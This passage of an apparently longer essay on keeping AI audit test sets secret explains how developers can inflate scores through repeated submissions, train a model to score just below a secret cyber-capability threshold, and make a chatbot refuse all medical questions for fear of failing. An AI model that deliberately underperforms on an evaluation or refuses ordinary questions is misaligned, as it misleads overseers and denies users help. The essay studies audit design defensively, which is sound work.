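The answers to hidden test cases can also leak through the score. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, and the auditor reports exactly how many answers were right. If a developer changes one answer and the score goes up by one, the new answer must be correct. With enough attempts, the developer could reconstruct the whole answer key this way.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a developer can inflate its score much faster. They studied competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams try to predict hidden answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In their example, a participant submits $k$ sets of random guesses on $n$ yes-or-no questions. Each set gets about half the answers right, some slightly more and some slightly fewer. The participant keeps the sets that got at least half right and, for each question, chooses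 the answer that most of them gave. Each of these sets is very slightly better than chance on the hidden questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With a probability of at least two thirds, the final score is at least

$$\frac12 + c\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

for some constant $c$. Blum and Hardt don't give its value, but the average gain from this strategy works out to about $0.22\sqrt{k/n}$ when $k$ is well below $n$.

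The table shows the average scores for 4,000 hidden questions. It also shows what the participant would score by submitting random guesses and keeping the best set.

| Scored attempts | Best single set of guesses | Majority vote | Either one on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.0% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt also tried the strategy on 12,000 simulated answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. That score became strongly inflated, while the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

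Kaggle participants can see the test questions but not the answers. The strategy also works when the questions are hidden, because a developer could submit programs that give a fixed random answer to any question and then combine them.

No developer would submit random guesses to a regulator, but it could use the same method on cases where its system is unsure. Suppose a system gets 95% of 4,000 cases right, including half of the 400 it is unsure about. By varying only the system's answers to those 400 over 40 scored attempts, the developer could get about 28 more right, which would raise the score to 95.7%. That small gain could be enough for a system just below a pass threshold to pass.

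The harm comes from letting each submission depend on earlier scores. If a developer had to name 400 systems in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, shows that about 5,400 cases would be enough to measure them all to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with about 2,050 for a single system. But when the developer can react to each score, keeping the average gain from the voting strategy alone below 3 points takes about 21,500 cases.

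Real participants seem to do much less damage than this. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, where the public scores were based on 3,600 hidden answers. Participants who use the score only to check whether their latest version clearly beats their best one learn very little about the hidden answers. But a company whose product is at stake may try harder to learn them.

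### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, makes everyone use scores in this harmless way. The auditor chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and scores each new submission in private. If the score beats the best reported score by more than one step, the auditor reports it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the auditor repeats the best reported score. A developer whose best reported score is 90% will get "90%" again whether its next version scores 90.6% or 82%, so it can't tell these versions apart, as the voting strategy requires.

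The proof works by counting what a developer could possibly hear. With steps of one point, the reported score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of possible feedback histories. For any one history, the developer's next submission is as good as fixed in advance, so the auditor can apply the bound for fixed systems to all the histories together. With a suitable step size, the error in the best reported score is at most of order

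$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, even a thousand times as many attempts would make little difference to the guarantee. But the guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 cases and 400 attempts, the best step size only limits the error to about 21 points, three times what the voting strategy gains against ordinary scores. Blum and Hardt's experiment is more encouraging. They used a version that reports an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error, and adapted their attack to it. The remaining inflation was no larger than one would expect from picking the luckiest of $k$ random guesses.

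The Ladder assumes that the hidden cases are independent random draws from the population of interest and, in its simplest form, that each participant has only one account. If a participant has several, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). NIST accepts face recognition software only from organisations with their own email addresses and a real web presence, which makes extra accounts harder to create. This rule would not stop a company from submitting through a subsidiary, or two developers from comparing scores.

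The Ladder reports only the best result so far, which is a further drawback for regulators. If a company's new version performs worse than its old one, the Ladder repeats the old score, and the company can keep quoting it. The auditor knows the new version's score, but acting on it would reveal some of the information the Ladder is meant to hide.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method for checking many findings against the same hidden data. It needs two sets of cases, one the analyst can study freely and one that stays hidden. In an audit, these would be a public practice set and a hidden test set drawn from the same distribution.

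The auditor runs each submission on both the practice set and the hidden set and compares the scores. If they differ by less than a threshold, the auditor reports the practice score, which the developer could have calculated itself. If they differ by more, the auditor reports the hidden score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the auditor stops answering. The auditor also varies the threshold slightly at random, so that a developer can't find the hidden score by gradually adjusting its submissions.

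With a threshold of 2 points, a developer that scores 92% on the practice set and 91.5% on the hidden set is told "92%". If the hidden score is 85%, it is told a score close to 85% and uses up part of the budget. A developer whose practice scores stay close to its hidden scores can therefore ask almost as often as it likes. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases, as long as the number of large discrepancies grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden cases.

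These growth rates omit very large constants. The formula in the proof requires about 55 million hidden cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that 100 answers are all within 5 points of the truth, while allowing for ten large discrepancies. The real requirement is probably far lower, because such proofs assume the worst case at every step. An auditor with a few thousand cases can still use the design, but the guarantee won't apply.

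Like the Ladder, the method assumes that the hidden cases are independent draws from the population. It also requires running the submission somewhere the developer can't see the hidden cases. Neither method helps if the developer has already logged the questions.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

The developer usually wants to keep its model secret as well. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ and $P_E$ be what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and $R_M$ and $R_E$ what each needs to learn from the other. The problem arises when

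$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, when each side needs something the other wants to hide. An auditor may need to know how a model's safeguards work, for instance, while the developer may want to see a failed question to check that the grading was fair. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. In some fields a leak would also be dangerous in itself, because questions about cyberattacks, for example, can contain harmful information.

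| Arrangement | Who sees the cases | Who holds the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Auditor and developer | Developer | Cases are safe for one use at most |
| Neutral host | Auditor and host | Developer and host | Both sides have to trust the host |
| Secure computation | Auditor | Developer | Very slow for large models |
| Trusted hardware | Auditor | Developer | Both sides have to trust the chip and its software |

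A *neutral host* receives the test cases from one party and the model from another. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of this kind for AI models in general. Outside groups supply unpublished data and a task, developers supply models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The first tests have 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on variations in the human genome and 3,000 on spotting public safety incidents in images, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that models may perform differently on other data and tasks.

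The programme started with results from a single example model, whose code is open. It has yet to show that companies will hand over models they keep secret. A leading model is much harder to send than face recognition software, because its weights are worth a great deal to a thief and the host would need expensive hardware to run it.

*Secure computation* lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. One common technique splits each secret number into random shares. To hide the number 12, its owner might keep 57 and give the other party 55, which add up to 112, or 12 if both sides ignore the hundreds. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. The parties can add hidden numbers by adding their shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes, which makes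 this method impractical for most audits of such models.

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proposes using secure computation to score a model on a hidden test, and demonstrates the idea on real data. This would also protect the developer from an unfair auditor, who couldn't examine the model and so couldn't write questions to exploit its particular weaknesses. Some versions of secure computation assume that both parties follow the procedure, though they may try to learn what they can from it. An auditor should choose a version that is also secure against a party that cheats.

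*Trusted hardware* is faster. The two sides send the encrypted model and test cases to a chip that decrypts them only inside a protected area and can prove which program it is running. They have to agree on that program beforehand and check that it doesn't leak anything. They also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

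None of these arrangements stops a developer from learning about the cases through its scores, because a score reported to the developer reveals the same information however securely the auditor calculated it.

### Limiting attempts, feedback and reuse

The simplest protection is to score fewer attempts. A developer that submits every four months, as NIST allows, makes 30 attempts in ten years. On 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the voting strategy would then raise its score by about 2 points, whereas with weekly attempts it could raise it by about 8. But a developer that has fixed a serious fault may have to wait months for confirmation. An auditor could test urgent repairs sooner, using separate cases.

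Reporting less detail also helps, but ordinary rounding helps very little. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, and Blum and Hardt's result applies to any rounding finer than about $1/\sqrt n$. For 4,000 cases that threshold is 1.6 percentage points, so even scores rounded to the nearest whole point would not be safe.

Reporting only "pass" or "fail" is much safer. If a system must handle all 300 hidden cases correctly, one that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing by luck. A developer might be allowed to submit ten such versions, stopping once one passes. It would learn only that each earlier version failed, so it could have chosen all ten at the start, and its chance of success is at most ten times 4.9%, or 49%. The auditor can bring that back to 5% by using about 530 cases, less than twice as many.

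Dwork and colleagues prove a more general rule. If all the feedback so far fits into $b$ bits, the chance of a misleading result is at most $2^b$ times what it would be without feedback. An exact score out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so one such score could raise the chance up to a thousandfold. But developers need some explanation of a failure before they can improve their systems. A summary such as "too many wrong doses for children" points them to the problem and reveals far less than the failed questions would.

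A test case that has gone through a developer's API or appeared in a published decision is no longer hidden and should not count in the next audit. Neither should close variants, such as other questions from the same template.

Buchsbaum and colleagues propose a limit on reusing cases that have leaked only through scores. If the auditor reports only "pass" or "fail" and adds some random noise to the decision, $n$ cases can be used to test roughly $n^2$ models before the cases need replacing. The constants are again very large. By the paper's formula, an auditor would need about 6 million cases to separate systems 10 points above the threshold from those 10 points below it with 90% confidence.

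A rougher rule may be more useful. If the auditor reports detailed scores and can tolerate an inflation of $t$, the formula for the voting strategy suggests retiring the set after about

$$k = n\left(\frac{t}{0.22}\right)^2$$

attempts by one developer. For 4,000 cases and a tolerance of one point, that is only eight attempts. The rule covers just one way of exploiting scores, and most developers won't try it, so the auditor should also keep some cases in reserve and test a system on them from time to time. If it does clearly worse on the reserve than on equally difficult reused cases, the reused ones are probably spent.

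When the system is available only through an API, it is safest to use each case in only one round of tests. The SAT works this way. Buchsbaum and colleagues report that about 1.8 million pupils took it in 2017 with only seven versions, because everyone tested on a given date took the exam at the same time. A regulator could likewise test all developers on the same day and then retire the cases. Developers could not directly use logged cases in the next round, though they would still see each question before answering it.

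New cases may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes results from different years difficult to compare. NIST can deal with this because it keeps the software that developers submit. When it obtains new photographs, it normally runs each developer's two most recent submissions on them. An auditor who reached last year's model through an API may find that the developer has since withdrawn it.

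## Which parts of a test should be public

An auditor that hides its test cases still has to decide whether to publish each of the other parts of the test: the topics, the scoring rule, the pass mark and the way it wrote the cases. China publishes the topics and pass marks of its chatbot test. The United States classifies its test of AI models' hacking abilities and has not released the rules of the programme around it.

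### The argument for secrecy

The argument for keeping a test secret goes roughly like this:

1. Developers find it cheaper to fit a system to known cases than to improve it.
2. The auditor can keep the cases secret.
3. Secrecy does not weaken developers' incentive to improve.
4. Secrecy does not stop people from contesting a result.
5. Therefore the auditor should keep the test secret.

The premises are more convincing for some parts of a test than for others.

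Whether a developer can fit a system to the test more easily than improve it depends on how closely the test matches what the regulator wants. Lenders, employers and public bodies often raise a similar concern, claiming that people would game their decision systems if they knew how these worked. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure seriously increases this risk only when four conditions hold. The system must rely on an imperfect proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know, people must be able to change what it measures, the change must be worth the effort and expense, and it must improve their result without making them more deserving. A borrower who pays off her debts because lenders reward it hasn't gamed the system, since she is now a better risk.

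The exact cases in an AI audit usually meet all four conditions, since a developer can easily store answers to them that help few users. Topics are different because a developer that expects a test on children's doses, and improves its chatbot's answers about them, helps parents. So the first premise is a good reason to hide the questions but a much weaker reason to hide their topics.

The obvious objection to the second premise is that test cases leak through developers' logs, repeated scores and the people who write the cases. Some developers also learn more from these leaks than others. Truong and colleagues cite research in which groups of people pool what they have learned about a hidden scoring rule, and some groups work out more of the rule than others. An AI company with many contacts in the industry would have a similar advantage over a start-up.

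An auditor can replace leaked questions before the next audit, but it can't easily replace its definition of a harmful answer or the list of topics that the law requires it to examine. This is a reason to keep the questions secret rather than the definition or the list. Cryptographers similarly follow Kerckhoffs's principle. They design a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, because a key is easier to replace than the whole system.

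The fourth premise looks weakest when the auditor makes mistakes. Suppose the law requires 95% accuracy, and a chatbot answers 96% of 1,000 hidden questions correctly. If the auditor's answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, the auditor will mark about 19 correct answers wrong. The chatbot will score about 94% and fail, and the developer can't find the auditor's errors without seeing the questions. Outsiders also can't tell whether the auditor was too lenient with a favoured company. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers can use the fear of gaming as an excuse to hide bias or poor work.

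Their remedy is to disclose different things to different audiences. An auditor could show the developer the cases its system failed once the verdict is out, let an independent expert inspect the whole set in confidence, and publish its methods and error rates. In the example, the developer would see 59 questions, about a third of them marked wrongly. The auditor would then have to replace all 59 with equally hard ones, or the next test would be easier. That is a burden, but a modest one compared with giving up either the secrecy of the other 941 questions or the right to appeal.

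That leaves the incentive to improve, which economists have studied in several settings.

### When announcing the topics works better

Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) compares exams with speed traps. Drivers who don't know where the police are will slow down everywhere if the expected fine is large enough, and nowhere if it is too small. Drivers who do know will slow down only where the police are. Whether it is better to reveal the locations depends on the size of the fine and the number of police.

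The same reasoning applies to an audit. Suppose a chatbot is unsafe on 100 topics, and making it safe on any one of them costs the developer $1 million. The auditor can test only ten topics and imposes a penalty for each one that fails. If the developer knows the list of 100 but not which ten the auditor will choose, each topic has a one in ten chance of being tested.

| Penalty per failed topic | Expected penalty per unsafe topic, choice hidden | Topics fixed, choice hidden | Topics fixed, choice announced |
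|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | 100 | 10 |
| $5 million | $0.5 million | 0 | 10 |
| $0.5 million | $0.05 million | 0 | 0 |

In general, if the auditor tests $k$ of $n$ topics, the penalty is $F$ and each repair costs $c$, secrecy makes the developer fix everything when

$$\frac{k}{n}\,F > c,$$

and nothing when the inequality is reversed. An announcement makes it fix the $k$ chosen topics as long as $F > c$. Lazear draws a similar conclusion about schools. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole subject if they don't know what the exam covers, but pupils who find learning very hard may give up, and they would learn more if the teacher told them what to study.

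This gives a regulator with weak penalties a reason to announce its topics, but not its questions. The model includes the assumption that a developer who prepares for a known topic makes its chatbot safe on that topic, just as a driver who slows down at a known speed trap is driving safely there. But a developer who knows the questions can store answers to them, which doesn't make the chatbot safe on anything else.

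A regulator may also have better options than those in the table. With a $5 million penalty, it could keep its choice hidden and test 21 topics instead of ten, which would be barely enough to make fixing all 100 worthwhile for the developer. Or it could announce ten different topics each year. If the repairs last, the developer will have fixed everything after ten years, but users who need the last ten topics will have a long wait.

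### Hiding the scoring weights

When an audit measures several things, the developer may work only on whichever is easiest to improve. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) studied whether hiding the scoring weights helps. In their model, as Truong and colleagues describe it, the person who sets the rewards announces two possible sets of weights and says that one will be chosen at random.

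Suppose a developer has ten months of engineering time to divide between a chatbot's medical accuracy and its fairness. Both scores start at zero. Each month of work raises the medical score by 6 points or the fairness score by 5. If the auditor announces that it will average the two scores, the developer does best by spending all ten months on medicine. The chatbot then scores 60 for medicine, 0 for fairness and 30 overall.

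Now suppose the auditor will count only one of the scores, and tosses a coin to choose which without telling the developer the result. A developer that cares only about its expected score will still spend all its time on medicine. But that gives it an even chance of scoring zero, which a developer that dislikes risk will want to avoid. If it values each doubling of its score equally, it will split its time evenly and score 30 for medicine and 25 for fairness. Its total is slightly lower than if it had worked only on medicine, but its fairness score is no longer zero.

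Ederer and colleagues show that such a scheme can beat the best public one if the developer is risk-averse and knows better than the auditor which task is easier for it. The second condition matters because an auditor who knew that medical improvements were easier could publicly give fairness more weight.

If the audit has a pass threshold, hiding the weights can lead a developer to work on only one score, which hiding them was supposed to prevent. If the developer in the example needs 25 points on whichever score the auditor counts, it can guarantee a pass with about nine months of work. If it needs 50, it can't reach that level on both scores, so its best strategy is to put all its effort into one and hope the auditor counts that one.

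Secret weights also invite suspicion, because an auditor who reveals them only after the results are in could have chosen them to pass one company and fail another. The auditor could address this by giving the weights to an independent body before the audit, but the developer would still be judged by a rule it had no way of knowing. That may be acceptable for a bonus scheme but is harder to accept for a fine.

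### Secret models in bank stress tests

Banks have argued with regulators about secret scoring rules for years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual stress test that estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed publishes the hypothetical recession, but it has not disclosed some details of the models that calculate the losses.

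Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analyse whether regulators should reveal their stress-test models to banks in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. Banks that know the model can buy assets it wrongly rates as safe, but banks that don't know it may avoid useful investments for fear of failing the test.

For example, suppose a bank would earn $10 million more by lending to small businesses than by buying government bonds. The bank thinks there is a one in three chance that the secret model will rate these loans as very risky, which would make the bank fail the test and lose $30 million. It would lose about $3.3 million on average by lending, so it buys the bonds, even if the loans are sound and the businesses need them. If the regulator makes the test easier, so that the chance of failing is only one in five, the bank would gain $2 million on average by lending, so it makes the loans. Leitner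 and Williams find that an easier test can solve the problem, but that revealing part of the model is sometimes better.

If an AI developer doesn't know which medical answers the auditor will count as harmful, it too may play safe and make its chatbot refuse all medical questions. People with reasonable questions will then get no help. China's 5% limit on refusing ordinary questions addresses this directly, as does a clear public definition of a harmful answer.

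The Fed has been moving towards disclosure. In 2019 it agreed to publish more about its models but withheld some details, partly because banks might change their holdings to improve their results without reducing their risks. Banking groups sued in December 2024 over the lack of transparency. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the full models and ask for public comments on them, although Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the change. In February 2026 the Fed decided not to change the capital requirements that depend on the test until 2027, when new ones could reflect those comments.

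This precedent has only limited relevance to hidden test cases. In a stress test, the regulator applies a formula to a bank's actual assets, and there are no secret questions. A bank can game the formula only by changing what it owns, which the regulator can see. But an AI developer that has the test questions can change its system's answers to those questions and nothing else. The Fed's change of direction therefore supports publishing scoring rules more than it supports publishing test cases.

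### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. Content means the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. Design means what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The SAT is one possible model. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. This lets outsiders dispute whether the exam is fair without seeing the next one. HELM, a set of AI tests from Stanford, publishes nearly everything, so anyone can check its questions for mistakes or train a model on them.

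Scale AI keeps its test questions private and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues point out that the tasks in its tests may resemble those in the data it sells, which would give its customers an advantage. Hiding the questions doesn't remove this conflict of interest and makes it harder for outsiders to investigate.

The proposal is inconsistent about the scoring rule. It first treats the rule as private content, but later includes it in the public design as "scoring criteria". There are good reasons both to keep the rule private and to publish it. Truong and colleagues observe that the public formula for ranking models on Chatbot Arena gives developers something to optimise for. But a company can't contest a verdict if it doesn't know how the auditor reached it.

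Auditors can avoid much of the difficulty by separating the standard from the tools that apply it. A regulator can explain in plain words what counts as a harmful answer and keep its keyword lists and automatic graders secret. It should then have people check a random sample of the automatic grades and publish how often they agree, because otherwise nobody outside will know whether the secret tools follow the public standard. For a legal audit, the whole division might look like this:

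| Part of the test | Public? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Only after retirement | A stored answer is cheap and helps few users |
| Keyword lists and automatic graders | No | Developers could avoid the words and keep the content |
| Definition of a failure | Yes | Developers need to know what the law requires |
| Weights and pass threshold | Yes | The auditor could otherwise choose them to suit the result |
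| Topics | Usually | Preparing for a topic often helps users |
| How the auditor wrote and checked the cases | Yes | Outsiders can look for gaps and bias |

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. They treat a test's validity, $B$, as something that wears out and needs renewal:

$$B_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,B_t + A.$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of validity the test loses in a year, and $A$ is the validity its owners add in that year. Publishing the questions increases $\delta$ because developers train on them, while publishing the procedures increases $A$ because scrutiny makes the owners more careful. With invented numbers, a test with secret questions and public procedures that starts at 100, loses 20% a year and gains 20 points stays at 100. If the owners also publish the questions and the loss rises to 50%, the test falls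 to 70 after a year. If they instead keep both secret and the gain drops to 10 points, it falls to 90.

The model assumes these effects, so it can't be evidence that they are real. It also leaves out a drawback of publishing procedures. In the model, only published questions help developers prepare, but detailed procedures can also reveal the test distribution, as China's published standard does. Auditors who publish their procedures should therefore expect developers to train for the kind of question those procedures describe.

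### A simulated market for AI tests

Truong and two co-authors of the proposal later helped build a simulation that complicates it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, funders, news media and a regulator. Each company's system has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the companies divide their budgets, and up to 13 benchmarks score their systems, each using a weighted average of the six abilities. Each group of customers has its own needs, and the simulation calculates how well a system meets them.

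Dave and colleagues then compared each benchmark's published scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched what it measured. They ran the market with fully public and fully private benchmarks. They ran each condition ten times with language models making the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator, and 50 times with fixed rules making them.

When language models made the decisions, making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When the decisions followed fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine and widened on four, including the same three. The gap on those three widened in all ten language-model runs and in at least 96% of the fixed-rule runs, so chance does not explain it.

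This happens because the simulation represents privacy by giving a private benchmark somewhat different weights on the six abilities than its public version. The difference in weights represents several things, including memorised questions, training on similar tasks and hidden questions that are deliberately harder.

A simplified example shows why the gap can widen. Suppose a medical benchmark is 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning, and a chatbot scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. Its overall score is

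$$0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 80 = 56.$$

If the private version is only 60% knowledge, the same chatbot gets

$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 80 = 62.$$

The chatbot's medical knowledge hasn't improved, and its users are no more satisfied. If their satisfaction was 52, the gap between it and the chatbot's score has grown from 4 points to 10. On a benchmark that mainly measures reasoning, the same kind of shift would lower the chatbot's score and usually narrow the gap. In the simulation, companies invested heavily in reasoning because many benchmarks rewarded it, so they scored higher on private tests that gave reasoning more weight.

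"Ten out of 13" is not the success rate of secrecy. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only how the benchmarks reported results, the gap moved in no consistent direction. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change came from rescoring the same systems with the private weights, and hardly any came from companies improving their systems or investing differently. The researchers also chose by hand how the weights would shift. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules.

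The simulation also calculates satisfaction, and nobody has checked the results against real users. Counting only the customers who care most about safety would reverse the result for four of the 13 benchmarks. The companies compete for places on public leaderboards, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the findings would hold where a regulator can keep a product off the market. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

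Auditors should worry that a hidden test can measure something different from what they publicly described, and that nobody outside will notice. An auditor who publishes a design should ask an independent reviewer to confirm that the hidden questions follow it. The auditor can also run several systems on both the hidden set and a public practice set that follows the same design. If systems that are good at reasoning do unusually well on the hidden set, its balance of questions has probably shifted from the design.

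### The secret US benchmark

Some test questions are dangerous in themselves, so keeping them secret may be justified even if no developer would ever cheat. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns tests of this kind. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

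The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark beyond a general statement that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations". One possible reason is that questions testing whether a model can break into computers might teach attackers how to do it. Another is that a list of the tested skills would reveal which attacks the NSA worries about, and perhaps which it can't yet stop.

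The threshold is also secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. A developer that knew it could train a model to score just below it. Developers usually want high scores, but lowering a score may be easier than raising one, because the model only has to get questions wrong that it could have answered. Keeping the threshold secret prevents very little if the scheme is really voluntary, since a company that doesn't want a review can decline one. Secrecy matters more if refusing is risky. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

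Keeping the framework itself secret is harder to defend. In early August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete and unclassified, but that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. People briefed on the contents told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models (Axios' *Scoop*). Companies that the White House hadn't invited to its meetings didn't know what the framework contained. This favours the large companies that have read the rules, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

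The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details of the tests should stay classified because attackers could use them. But it sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. In its view, such a review is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that opinion is not reassuring if nobody can check it. People may also suspect that a company passed because of its political connections.

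Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first 132 pages, released in September, revealed very little (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny (2026), *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*).

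The legal grounds for withholding that document were Exemption 1, which covers classified national security information; Exemption 3, which covers information that another law protects; and Exemption 5, which covers privileged material such as internal deliberations. The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the government has since classified the framework or only parts of it were unclassified.

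Cofone and Strandburg's four conditions help show how much of this secrecy is necessary. Developers and criminals could exploit the benchmark's questions, and developers could also exploit an exact threshold. But a company can't make a model look less dangerous by learning who the trusted partners are, how the government will protect the model's weights or how to challenge a decision. The government could publish this information, along with a general description of a covered model, such as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Reviewers with security clearance but no role in the NSA's decisions could then inspect the classified questions and report whether they test for the capabilities described.

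## Random selection of cases and audit dates

A developer cannot predict which cases and dates will count in an audit if the auditor chooses them at random and keeps the selection secret. The auditor can still publish its topics, its pass mark and even the number of cases it will draw. Random selection alone gives a fair sample, but the developer can prepare for the chosen cases and dates if the auditor announces them. American air monitors, for example, follow a fixed six-day calendar. Drawing the dates by lottery and then publishing them would protect the air no better, because polluters could still plan around them.

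### Public and private audit schedules

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports on its own compliance over 12 rounds. Each round stands for six months, the interval at which very large platforms must report under the EU's Digital Services Act. The true value of the company's compliance measure starts at 50% and drifts slightly at random. The auditor checks four of the 12 rounds, chosen at random, and learns the true value for each round it checks. It raises the alarm if the reported value $\hat m$ differs from the true one by more than

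$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases behind the report. With 1,000 cases and a value near 50%, the limit is 3.1 percentage points. A dishonest company overstates its result by 5 points, so the auditor will catch it in any round that it both checks and finds overstated.

| What the company does | Caught within 12 rounds | Average rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
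| Knows the schedule and overstates only in unaudited rounds | Never | – |
| Doesn't know the schedule and always overstates | Always | 1.3 |
| Guesses the schedule and overstates in the other rounds | Always | 2.1 |

Each row summarises 30 simulated runs. The company that guesses names four rounds and overstates in the other eight. It escapes only if its four guesses match the auditor's four choices exactly, which has one chance in 495. In general, if a company misbehaves in $r$ of $T$ rounds and the auditor privately picks $K$ of them, the chance of catching it is

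$$1-\binom{T-r}{K}\bigg/\binom{T}{K}.$$

With four checks in 12 rounds, the chance of catching a company is 86% if it misbehaves in four rounds, 58% if it misbehaves in two and 33% if it misbehaves in one. Checks on a private schedule therefore usually expose lasting misconduct but often miss a brief lapse, even one at an especially harmful time, such as just before an election.

The data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to make each kind of misreporting visible, not to match any real platform. The simulated companies follow fixed scripts and gain or lose nothing by being caught. The company that always overstates keeps doing so after the auditor detects it, so it misleads the public in as many unaudited rounds as the company that knew the schedule. A private schedule helps people only if detection leads to a penalty or a repair.

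Burnat and Davidson also tried a policy of checking rarely at first and then every round after a suspicious result. The company knew the dates of the two initial checks and reported honestly on both, so the extra checks never began. It could overstate its result in ten rounds, compared with eight under a public schedule of four checks.

Random audit dates also don't help the auditor catch overstated results that are based on too few cases. Another simulated company based its reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widened the auditor's limit to more than 9 points. The auditor therefore missed the 5-point overstatement even in the rounds it checked. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught this company at the first check, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 400 cases to report.

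Fixing the number of checks at four also lets a company know, after the fourth, that it will not be checked again that period. On average, 1.6 of the 12 rounds remain at that point. The auditor can avoid this by deciding separately in each round whether to check, with a one in three chance of doing so. The number of checks will then vary, and there is a 0.8% chance that the auditor never checks.

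Spreading the tests over several dates also improves the estimate. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of cases on half of all days and in 5% on the others, for an average failure rate of 3%. An auditor who runs 1,000 cases on one random day will report a rate near 1% or 5%, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. Running 100 cases on each of ten random days reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points.

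### Keeping notice short

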